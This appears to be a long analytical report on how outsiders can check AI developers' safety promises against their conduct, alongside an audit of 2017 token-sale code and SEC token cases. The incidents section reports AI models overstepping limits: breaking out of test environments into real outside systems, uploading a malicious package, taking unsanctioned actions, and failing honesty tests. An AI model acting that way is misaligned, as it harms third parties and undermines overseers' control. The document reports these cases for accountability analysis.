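Three commitments in Anthropic's policy depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

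To test any of these, a checker would need information about several companies' unreleased models and private safeguards. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. The first two commitments also would not apply in a close race against rivals with weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. Outsiders can mostly check only whether Anthropic makes the required disclosures. If Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with its rivals, it has to discuss that comparison in the Risk Report. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the trust have to approve the report.

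A developer can make this dependence easy to see. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out a plan with three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, in which embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's, verify that it keeps its commitments. The other steps require cooperation among companies and then among governments. A checker can hold Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

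#### Silent edits

A developer can change a web page without telling anyone, and the old wording may be hard to find. Saving a dated copy of each framework before comparing it with the developer's conduct avoids this problem. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracking service, stores copies of OpenAI's framework page with a hash, which is a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file does. It compared the copies from September 7 and 9, 2026 and found changes to the page's formatting and related links, but not to the framework's substance.

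The developers' own change logs help but have gaps. OpenAI promises to explain only material changes, and has up to 30 days after a change to publish the explanation. Its legal department oversees updates, and material updates go to board committees "for oversight", with no stated power of approval. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for its recent small revisions, but in May 2026 its list of versions had no comparison for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite.

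A change that a developer discloses can matter as much as one it makes silently. In July 2026 Anthropic changed its deadline for updating Claude's public Constitution, which describes how Anthropic's models should behave. Anthropic had planned to publish a new version within 90 days of relevant internal updates. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, which could be much later. Anthropic logged this as a clarification, and only a reader who had recorded the original deadline would see how far the date could move.

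### The case for flexible wording

Developers have good reasons not to fix every detail in advance. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a round of tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and said the extra time had produced better tests. It also found that the short interval led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months. The same policy required a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger point, a figure more precise than the science of testing could support.

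*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, argues more broadly that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. It also notes that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The company's other reason for the rewrite was that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace.

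The argument that knowledge is changing is convincing for test methods and lists of safeguards, but weaker for deadlines, records and publication. Nobody can say which test of biological knowledge will be best in two years, but a developer can still promise to publish, before each release, which test it chose and what result would count as crossing the threshold. It can also promise not to apply amendments to a model it is already assessing. The argument about competition gives a reason to promise less, but not to word a promise so that outsiders can't tell what it requires.

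A checker can record the developer's reason for each change and see whether the developer had learned something that made the promise obsolete, as the case for flexibility assumes, or changed it for another reason. Anthropic's Roadmap has an example of each. The company stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution because it had learned that the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed. It postponed a prototype of a highly secure research environment from May 15 to September 30, 2026, because it had moved the resources to another security goal. That may have been a sensible choice, but Anthropic hadn't learned anything that made the original date obsolete.

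## Comparing promises with code: an audit of fifty token sales

After splitting a document into separate claims, a checker has to compare each one with what the developer delivered. Cohney and colleagues did this for the fifty token sales that raised the most money in 2017, about $2.6 billion in total. They checked promises that software could enforce, because token enthusiasts argued that buyers hardly needed regulators or courts when an unchangeable smart contract enforced the rules. If the enthusiasts were right, the protections that sellers advertised should have been in the code.

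### How the researchers compared documents with code

Cohney and colleagues started from a list on the tracking site Coinschedule. They added two large sales that the site had missed and dropped one because they could not find its original white paper. They then collected each project's white paper, sale terms, blog posts and website. Some promises came from less formal sources, such as a Bitcoin forum post promising that BitClave's team could not sell tokens for two years.

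Next the researchers obtained the code. Developers usually write Ethereum smart contracts in Solidity, a programming language that a trained person can read, and a compiler translates it into bytecode, the machine language that Ethereum runs. Many developers post their Solidity on Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum records. Etherscan can confirm that the posted code matches the bytecode on the blockchain. Without that confirmation, a seller could display one program and run another. Etherscan had not confirmed the match for a few of the projects, and the researchers did not check those themselves.

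A typical contract had between 500 and 1,000 lines. The researchers read each contract function by function, using the developers' comments to help work out what each line was for. For each type of protection, they recorded whether the seller had promised it and whether the code contained it. They worked as a sophisticated investor with limited time might, so they did not look for security flaws or try to decipher bytecode.

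### What the code had to contain

The researchers looked at three kinds of rule: limits on the supply of tokens, restrictions on insiders, and powers to change the contract.

A limit on supply protects buyers because each new token can make the existing ones less valuable. To enforce the limit, the contract has to store a maximum and reject any request for new tokens that would exceed it. Some sellers also promised to destroy ("burn") some tokens, such as those left unsold. The code can do this by reducing both the holder's balance and the total supply, or the holder can send the tokens to an address that nobody controls.

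Vesting stops founders and employees from selling their tokens immediately and abandoning the project. The contract has to record how many tokens each insider will receive and when, and block any transfer before that date. Vesting also depends on the supply limit, because founders who can create new tokens for themselves can sell those while the original ones are still locked.

For modification, the researchers checked whether the seller could change the rules of tokens that people already owned, a power buyers might not want the seller to have. A developer can create this power by splitting a token into two contracts. Buyers deal with the first, which contains little more than the address of the second, and the second contains the rules. The developer can then change the rules by replacing that address. The researchers expected sellers with this power to tell buyers about it and its limits.

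### How many promises were in the code

The researchers could check supply, burning and vesting for 45 of the fifty projects.

| Protection | Promised | Promised and coded | Promised but not coded | Coded without a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on supply | 40 | 29 | 11 | 1 |
| Burning | 19 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Insider vesting | 36 | 11 | 25 | 1 |

Sellers coded almost three quarters of the supply limits they had promised, but less than a third of the vesting schedules. Vesting is the protection that restricts the founders. It also takes more code than a supply limit, but eleven projects wrote it, and most of the others had tens of millions of dollars to spend.

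For 48 projects, the researchers could check whether the code let the seller change the tokens. It did in twelve, and eight of those twelve sellers had not told buyers. Three other sellers said they could change their tokens, but the researchers found no function for doing so in the code.

Across all four tests, 31 of the 45 fully checked projects had at least one promise missing from the code or an undisclosed power to change it. The other 14 had neither, although some had promised very little.

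### Two projects from claim to code

The messaging company Kik sold a token called Kin, and its documents were unusually precise. Kik said it would create ten trillion Kin, offer one trillion for sale, and keep three trillion, of which it would receive a tenth each quarter. The other six trillion would go to a new Kin Foundation, which would release 0.061 percent of its remaining tokens each day. Kik even calculated how many tokens the foundation would have left on March 12, 2019, 435 days after the assumed start. Anyone can reproduce the figure of about 4.6 trillion by computing 6 trillion × (1 − 0.00061)^435.

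The researchers found the supply limit in the code. Before creating tokens for a buyer, the contract checked both the buyer's personal limit and the overall limit, though its owner could change the personal limits at any time. The code also contained the schedule for Kik's three trillion tokens, but the researchers found no trace of the daily release of the foundation's six trillion. Whoever had the private key, in effect the password, to a separate contract controlled those tokens, and nothing in the code ensured that the key holder was the foundation rather than Kik.

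The study still counts Kin's vesting as promised and coded. That is true of Kik's share, but the code had no release schedule for two thirds of the tokens Kik had set aside. A checker could avoid this problem by recording the two schedules as separate claims.

Monaco, a payment card project, was the only one to fail all four tests. Its white paper, as quoted by Cohney and colleagues, promised that the smart contract would stop accepting money at 888,888 ether. The founders' tokens would be "locked in a smart contract" for three months, and tokens for future employees for twelve. Holders would be able to destroy their tokens at any time for a share of a pool of assets. The researchers found none of these functions in the code. They did find that Monaco could propose new rules, which would apply after three days to every holder who had not opted out, a power the white paper had not mentioned.

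### Whether buyers noticed

Buyers seem to have rewarded sellers' promises without checking whether the code contained them. Robert Bartlett, a law professor, helped the researchers compare the tokens' prices after the sales. Tokens whose sellers had promised vesting gave better returns than tokens whose sellers had not. But among the tokens with promised vesting, those with vesting in their code did no better than those without it. The pattern was similar for supply limits.

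The price data alone are weak evidence, because buyers who had read the code might have adjusted what they paid at the sale, and later returns would not show that. The sample also includes only very successful sales, and a project whose bad code put buyers off might never have reached the top fifty.

Events in July 2018 are more convincing evidence. After hackers attacked Bancor, one of the fifty projects, several prominent people in the industry complained angrily that developers could change some tokens at will. Anyone could have learned this from the code, but the industry had rarely discussed it before. Investment guides and rating sites had also paid little attention to code.

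Buyers may have had sensible reasons not to check the code. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann reviewed the study for Jotwell, a website where academics recommend new legal research. He suggested that buyers might have expected to win a fraud case if necessary, or thought that the founders would gain more by building the project than by looting it. Cohney and colleagues anticipate this argument and answer that it undermines the case for token sales, because sellers can't argue that code makes regulation unnecessary if buyers are protected by courts and reputations.

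They also doubt that most buyers cared. Some were probably speculating on a bubble, hiding illegal money or gambling with earlier gains from cryptocurrency. A venture capital firm might have cared, but it could have negotiated a private agreement that protected nobody else.

Whatever the reason, publishing the evidence was not enough to get buyers to hold issuers to their promises. Each buyer would have had to study hundreds of lines of code, or pay someone who could, to protect what was often a small stake. One competent team could have done the work for everyone, but this study appeared in 2019, after the market had collapsed. Customers of AI developers have even less reason to check, since other people could bear much of the harm.

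### Why missing code did not always mean a broken promise

Grimmelmann wrote that it was hard to see the sales as anything but "open-and-shut fraud", because the code itself was proof that it did not match the promises. Saule Omarova was more careful in a later review for Jotwell, writing that the promised results might never materialize, because nobody had written the software to produce them.

Omarova's version fits the evidence better, because a seller could keep most of these promises without code. A company can use an employment contract to forbid its founders to sell, or the founders can choose not to sell. In the passages that Cohney and colleagues quote, only four of the 25 projects with uncoded vesting (EOS, Storj, Monaco and OmiseGO) said they would use a smart contract. The others promised a result without saying how they would achieve it. Buyers in those projects had weaker protection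 than code would have given them, but the missing code did not show that the seller had lied.

Even a promise that named a smart contract could be hard to score. Storj promised to put most of its unsold tokens into time-locked contracts. The researchers believe that its team later did so by hand, using a separate contract. They counted the vesting as uncoded because the transfer was not automatic and came after the sale had begun. The Basic Attention Token also used a separate contract, but its developers moved the tokens there before the sale, so the researchers counted its vesting as coded. The distinction makes sense for a buyer deciding whether to invest, since only the Basic Attention Token's lock existed before the sale, but it does not measure whether either seller kept its promise.

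The figures for burning need similar care. In four of the seven cases of missing code (Tezos, OmiseGO, Aeternity and Grid+), the seller had described burning as part of a later network or service, so the code did not necessarily belong in the contract that the researchers read. The study also counts Bancor as having promised burning and coded it, but the quoted passage comes from an outside reviewer who recommended removing the function.

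### What the audit could not cover

The code was not always available. Filecoin, the largest sale on the list, had not yet released any. Three other projects had made their main rules available only as bytecode, and ATB Coin had collected money at an ordinary blockchain address without a smart contract. One of the bytecode projects, Blackmoon, had promised that a smart contract would lock its founders' tokens. The relevant program was public, but checking it would have required an expert in reverse engineering.

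Finding the right function in the code also did not prove that the token would work well. Paragon, a project for the cannabis industry, passed all the tests that applied to it. But its code burned half of all transaction fees, and when the researchers modeled those fees, they found that the burning would eventually use up the entire supply of tokens.

Even when a rule in the code matched the seller's promise, it did not show that the seller was building the product. By January 2019, eleven of the fifty projects had not released even an early version or a demonstration. Polybius had promised a digital bank but released a different project. The fifty largest sales may differ from the hundreds of smaller ones in 2017, so these percentages may not hold for the whole market.

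### Which AI safety claims an outsider could audit

The audit was possible because most of the code was public and readable, many of the promises were discrete, and the researchers could usually tell whether the code contained a matching function. AI safety claims rarely meet all three conditions.

| Claim | Can outsiders see the evidence? | Is the claim discrete? | Is there a yes or no test? |
|---|---|---|---|
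| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report within six months of the last one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models | No | Yes | Yes |
| A developer ran a named test before releasing a model | Only what it chooses to publish | Yes | Yes |
| A released model refuses to help with biological weapons | Partly, by prompting it | No, it covers countless possible requests | Only for each request |
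| The remaining risk from a model is acceptable | No | No | No |

Claims about publishing documents most closely match the token promises. AI developers have been more open than the eight token sellers with undisclosed powers, because the developers say they may revise their frameworks.

Claims about how a released model behaves are harder to audit than the token claims, even though anyone can try the model. Someone who reads all 700 lines of a contract can establish that no function creates extra tokens, but no amount of prompting can establish that a model will never give dangerous help. A tester can find a failure, or estimate how often failures occur on a chosen set of requests, but the next request may produce something new. The developer may also change the model between tests.

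Publishing the weights solves only part of this problem. Outsiders can then keep a fixed copy and test it for as long as they like, but the weights are even harder to read than bytecode. An expert with enough time can work out a token's rules from its bytecode, but researchers cannot yet find the rule in a model's billions of weights that makes it refuse a request, or confirm that the rule has no exceptions.

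Claims about encryption and pre-release testing are more promising subjects for an audit, because they are already specific enough for a yes or no answer. An auditor could check them with existing methods, given access to the company's records and some assurance that the records are complete.

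## Comparing AI safety frameworks with what developers did

Cohney and colleagues could compare a white paper with a program that did exactly what its code specified. Someone checking an AI developer usually has to compare two of the developer's own documents, the safety framework and the system card. This can show whether the developer published what it said it would, but rarely whether it ran the tests and took the precautions the documents describe. Much of what outsiders know about those tests and precautions has come from incidents.

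### How to check a release

An outsider can check a new model in five steps:

1. Save dated copies of the framework and any document it relies on, before the release if possible.
2. List every duty that this release triggers.
3. Look for each duty in the system card and in whatever else the developer published at launch.
4. Ask the developer about anything missing, in a question it could answer with a document, a date, or a yes or no.
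5. Record the answer, or the lack of one, beside the duty.

A checker can easily save the wrong text. The OpenAI framework page that ConductAtlas tracks has eight sentences. OpenAI's commitments are in a separate PDF of about twenty pages, which a checker also has to save.

### The missing risk tiers at OpenAI

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that disputed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, did a check of this kind in September 2026. The group is a committed critic of OpenAI. In June 2025 it helped publish a long report on the company's conduct, which its partner, the Tech Oversight Project, announced in *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). But the Midas Project's September complaint relies on public documents, so readers can test it.

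The complaint covered three releases after OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the Midas Project read the framework as a commitment to assign each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories. None of the three system cards contained a tier. California law requires OpenAI to follow its framework, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

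OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it still described as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI said the newer document explains how those existing practices correspond to legal requirements.

The two sides disagree about what OpenAI promised, and the wording of OpenAI's framework gives each of them some support. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and that it will publish "details of these assessments" in system cards "or in other reporting" at launch. It does not say it will publish the tiers themselves, and it promises to use tiers only where practicable. OpenAI could therefore have assigned every tier internally, or none, without the system cards showing which.

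The strength of the complaint varies by category.

| Category | Tiers in the framework | What OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | A "critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Tests under the Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | No tier |
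| Loss of control | Three, partly exploratory | Chapters on alignment and monitoring, but no tier |

The missing tier for cyberattacks is mostly a difference in naming. OpenAI's "critical" rating means a model can carry out advanced attacks on its own, and tier 3 in the newer framework describes much the same ability, so a reader can work out one from the other. OpenAI had no tiers to assign for manipulation.

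The Midas Project has a better case on loss of control. OpenAI states in the framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe such harm would be. As the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, although it does cover part of that risk, AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has many pages on related questions, such as whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or evades monitoring. It also covers outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. This is much of the evidence someone would need to choose a tier, but without the tier, a reader cannot tell what OpenAI concluded from it.

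On the public evidence, OpenAI arguably broke its promise to publish details of its loss-of-control assessment. The complaint is weak for the other three categories, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used the tiers internally. The June preview is a less certain case than the other two releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI had limited it to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has deployed externally, which probably includes models released only to partners, but OpenAI could contest that.

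Asking OpenAI whether it had assigned GPT-6 Astra a tier for loss of control, and in which document, might have settled more. Its general statement of confidence did not address either point. The company seems to have kept to its own reading since then. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published two months after the complaint, still follows the Preparedness Framework's categories in its assessments of dangerous capabilities: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

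### Broken, changed and unverifiable promises

The term "broken promise" should apply only if the promise was clear and still in force when it fell due, and the developer did not keep it. Critics often use the term for every gap between a framework and a developer's conduct, but developers also change promises before they fall due and make promises that outsiders cannot check.

#### Broken promises and late system cards

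Few public cases meet the full test for a broken promise. One minor case is a round of tests that Anthropic finished three days late. Another may be the release of a coding model by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The technology site The Information reported that the release breached xAI's own safety policy (Drew, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*). The report came out in the autumn of 2025, in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. The law was not yet in force, so xAI's policy was still voluntary.

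Late system cards are harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but its model card, Google's name for a system card, is dated April 16. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 that year, and its model card is dated August 20. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. People used the Google and xAI models for weeks before they could read the developers' accounts of the risks.

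It is less clear whether anyone broke a promise. Google and OpenAI had told the White House in 2023 that they would report on the safety of significant new models. But that commitment set no deadline and covered only models more powerful than any then available. Google had also labeled the March version of Gemini experimental. xAI had not signed the White House commitments. A clause requiring a system card by the day of release would have made all three cases easy to decide.

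A promise with a deadline is easy to check even when the two sides distrust each other. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that its nonprofit foundation would add a director from outside the for-profit company's board within a year. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed this as the bare minimum, since only two of the eleven directors now sat outside the company's board, but accepted that OpenAI had met the requirement.

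#### Changed promises

Anthropic changed a promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework and removed its commitment to pause. Outsiders do not know whether the old commitment would ever have forced a pause, so they cannot say how much the change affected Anthropic's conduct.

OpenAI also removed a commitment in April 2025, when it dropped manipulation from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, a change critics recalled when the newer framework appeared (Marchetti, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*). Harmful manipulation returned as a category in May 2026, but without tiers. A reader who compared only the lists of risks might think OpenAI had fully restored the commitment.

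A developer also invites suspicion if it changes its safety rules just as they are about to apply, because it may be doing so to allow a release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because GPT-6 Astra had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The promises attached to that threshold were about to apply.

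There is evidence against that suspicion here. OpenAI had added new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. It also says in *Path to Astra* that it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release under the Preparedness Framework. A checker would want to test that conclusion against both the version of the framework in force before the rewrite began and the version in force on the day of release. If Astra satisfied both, the rewrite did not change the result.

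#### Unverifiable promises

After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, outside experts asked whether one of them had already reached the critical threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework implied that it had. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). Because the model was internal, outsiders had no system card to consult, and without answers from OpenAI they could not tell whether it had kept its promises about critical models.

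Developers do sometimes act on these promises. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that in September 2026 OpenAI called off the model's October release after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. This is what one would expect from a company that took seriously its commitment not to deploy unsafe models. It is better evidence than a statement of intent because cancelling a launch costs money. But one cancellation cannot show how many other models should have failed or how strict the tests were.

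### Scoring many companies at once

The result of checking a single release depends on which developer the checker chooses. Researchers have reduced this problem by asking many companies the same questions, but their findings still depend on what the companies publish.

#### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

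The team gathered what each company had published about its own conduct up to the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company, giving a point where they found enough evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded promises, such as a promise to "protect children" that didn't say how.

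The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta and Amazon each scored 67 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero.

A company could score zero and still have protected its weights, because the companies had promised to protect them but not to describe how. A full description could also help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have said more. This is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but a zero is not evidence that a company broke the promise, which remains unverifiable for most of them.

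High scores warrant the same caution. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many got full scores because they made no products that generate either. The eight that did averaged 84 percent. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI's 83 percent therefore means that the researchers found public evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators, not that the company kept 83 percent of its promises.

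For a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues discuss, journalists asked the seven original signatories about the commitments, and six replied. The article's findings largely matched those of Wang and colleagues. This is some evidence that the scores were not just a product of the search method, but both methods relied on the companies' own accounts.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them. They recommend that companies state in advance what evidence would show success, and report on their progress after, say, six months. They say a 2024 White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse adopted some of their recommendations. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a later, "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on September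 29, 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports.

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they relied mostly on public documents and press reports, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey.

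Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The best grade was a B- for safety frameworks and a B+ for sharing information. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

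These grades measure the quality of a company's framework, not whether the company kept its promises. A company could raise its grade by promising more, whether or not it followed through, and a company that promised very little could get an F even if it did everything it promised. Wang and colleagues are more informative about compliance because they held every company to the same existing text, although their evidence stops at the end of 2024.

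The index is also a poor guide to change over time. The top score in an earlier edition was 2.64, almost the same as in 2026, yet press coverage of the new edition emphasized companies' retreat from their pledges. Both can be true, because a company can weaken one commitment and improve elsewhere, and the earlier edition scored only seven companies. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described the leading companies as having "quietly" backed away, but Anthropic announced its rewrite and defended it in public.

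### What incidents revealed about Anthropic's models

Weeks after Anthropic came first in the index, it began to report failures that readers could not have found in its published policy. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

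Anthropic judged this to be misaligned behavior as well as a configuration error, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

The incidents provided evidence that is hard to get from a framework. They showed that the barrier between a test and the outside world had failed, which an outsider could otherwise have learned only by inspecting Anthropic's systems. They also showed how the models behaved in a situation the testers had not planned, in which the models' instructions conflicted with what they could observe.

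Even so, the incidents do not establish that Anthropic broke its promise about the safeguards in its Risk Reports. To show a breach, a checker would have to find a safeguard in an earlier report that should have kept the tests isolated, then show that Anthropic neither followed it nor reported the failure. The incidents also do not refute Anthropic's opinion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low, since the models were reckless rather than secretive and the harm was far from catastrophic. They are a reason to ask how Anthropic knows its other test environments are isolated.

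Anthropic wrote this assessment of its own models, so outside evidence is valuable. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Comparing their rates would require knowing how many tests each model was given, so these counts do not show that Mythos 5 was more dangerous. Anthropic's four cases did not include one that the British testers had reported, so its list was incomplete.

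Meta has also reported that models escaped a test environment. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would penalize those that search hardest and report most. A company with no reported incidents may have run safer tests, or it may have missed incidents that occurred. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of two US government agencies in mid-2026, and Görgen writes that the company had not noticed.

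When a developer discloses an incident, a checker can look in the saved framework and system cards for the safeguard that should have prevented it, and then see whether the developer's next report explains the failure. This works only if someone reports the incident. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California should apply its AI law, argues that the state still needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

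## Disclosure rules: from token registration to AI framework laws

Outsiders who compare a developer's promises with its conduct must rely mostly on what the developer chose to publish. Governments can compel disclosure, as the SEC began to do with US token sellers in 2017. It applied a legal test from 1946 that made promises of future work a reason to regulate the sale. California, New York and Illinois have since passed disclosure laws for AI developers, and these laws work differently.

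### The Howey test

The test comes from *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.*, a Supreme Court case about orange groves. A Florida company sold small strips of its groves, many of them to hotel guests who lived elsewhere and knew nothing about growing oranges. Most buyers also signed a service contract with a sister company, which tended the trees, sold the fruit and paid the buyers a share of the profits. The sellers said they were selling land. The court decided that the land and the services together amounted to an investment contract, which US law treats as a security, like a share or a bond.

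In an investment contract, people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect a profit from the entrepreneurial or managerial efforts of others. Anyone who offers a security to the public must either register it with the SEC, by filing required disclosures before the sale, or qualify for an exemption.

Most token buyers paid into a shared project and hoped the price would rise, so the argument was usually about whose efforts would raise it. If a network already works and its token is a ticket to use it, a buyer depends less on anyone's future work. A roadmap, however, is written evidence that the seller still has work to do and that the tokens will be worth little if the seller doesn't do it. Many sellers called their product a "utility token" to suggest an ordinary purchase, but courts applying the test look at the economics of a deal and ignore its label.

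The SEC first applied the test to tokens in its DAO Report of July 25, 2017. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on smart contracts. In the spring of 2016 it sold about 1.15 billion tokens for ether then worth roughly $150 million. Holders were to share the profits and vote on which projects to fund, but in June an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted almost a third of the ether.

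The votes made this case harder than the orange groves, because people who run a business themselves are not relying on the efforts of others. The SEC found that the votes gave holders little control. The founders had chosen the "curators" who decided which proposals could go to a vote, and thousands of scattered, anonymous holders could hardly organize against them. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities, but it brought no charges and published the report as a warning to other sellers.

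### Munchee, Airfox and Paragon

Munchee, a San Francisco company with a working iPhone app for reviewing restaurant meals, went ahead with a token sale despite the warning. In October 2017 it published a white paper for a token called MUN, hoping to raise about $15 million. In it, the company cited the DAO Report and said that a "Howey analysis" had found no significant legal risk, but it did not include the analysis.

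*In the Matter of Munchee Inc* (2017), the SEC order that settled the case, concluded that the company's MUN tokens were securities, contrary to its marketing. Munchee's roadmap for 2018 and 2019 included a smart contract for using tokens inside the app and wallets to hold them. The company said it would pay reviewers in tokens and persuade restaurants to accept them. None of this existed yet, and nobody could buy anything with a MUN. Munchee wrote in a blog post that the tokens would become more valuable as more people joined, and it shared a video whose maker speculated that $1,000 could become $94,000. It advertised on forums for cryptocurrency investors instead of to restaurant owners, and its promoters translated the sale documents for South Korea and Russia, where the app was not available.

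Munchee's violation was selling a security without registering it, and the SEC did not accuse the company of lying about any of this. Sales opened on October 31, SEC staff contacted Munchee the next day, and the company stopped the sale within hours. It had not delivered any tokens, and it returned about $60,000 to about 40 buyers.

By then Airfox, in Boston, had finished its sale, raising about $15 million from more than 2,500 buyers. The money was for an app that would let people with prepaid phones earn tokens by viewing advertisements and spend them on airtime. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of CarrierEQ, Inc., d/b/a Airfox* (2018), the sale terms required buyers to agree that they wanted the tokens for airtime and not as an investment. But the app was a prototype that the company described as "really just for the ICO". The white paper included a budget that put half the money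 toward engineering and research, and a timeline of milestones that ended in the second quarter of 2018.

Paragon, the cannabis project whose token rules Cohney and colleagues found in its code, had raised about $12 million. Payments Dive's *SEC settles charges with Airfox, Paragon Coin over ICO registrations* reports about 8,323 buyers.

Both companies settled on November 16, 2018, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2018) said these were its first cases fining token sellers solely for failing to register. An SEC official called the orders a model for other token sellers that wanted to comply with the law. Each company agreed to register its tokens using Form 10, file regular reports for at least a year and offer refunds. The law firm Steptoe's *A Thanksgiving Feast* explains that Form 10 requires much the same information as a company gives before its first sale of shares,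 apart from the details of the offering.

Buyers had three months to send in a claim. They could recover what they had paid, plus interest, minus any income from the tokens, or claim damages if they had already sold them. Both companies missed their original repayment deadline (dates in The Block's *After SEC settlements, 3 firms have missed deadlines to repay investors*), and the results were poor.

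| | Munchee | Airfox | Paragon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About $60,000 | About $15 million | About $12 million |
| Buyers | About 40 | More than 2,500 | About 8,323 |
| Filings required by the settlement | None | Form 10, then regular reports for at least a year | Form 10, then regular reports for at least a year |
| Refund offered | The full price | The price plus interest, for those who claimed | The price plus interest, for those who claimed |
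| What buyers received | The full price | About $3.2 million | $167,665, approved in December 2022 |

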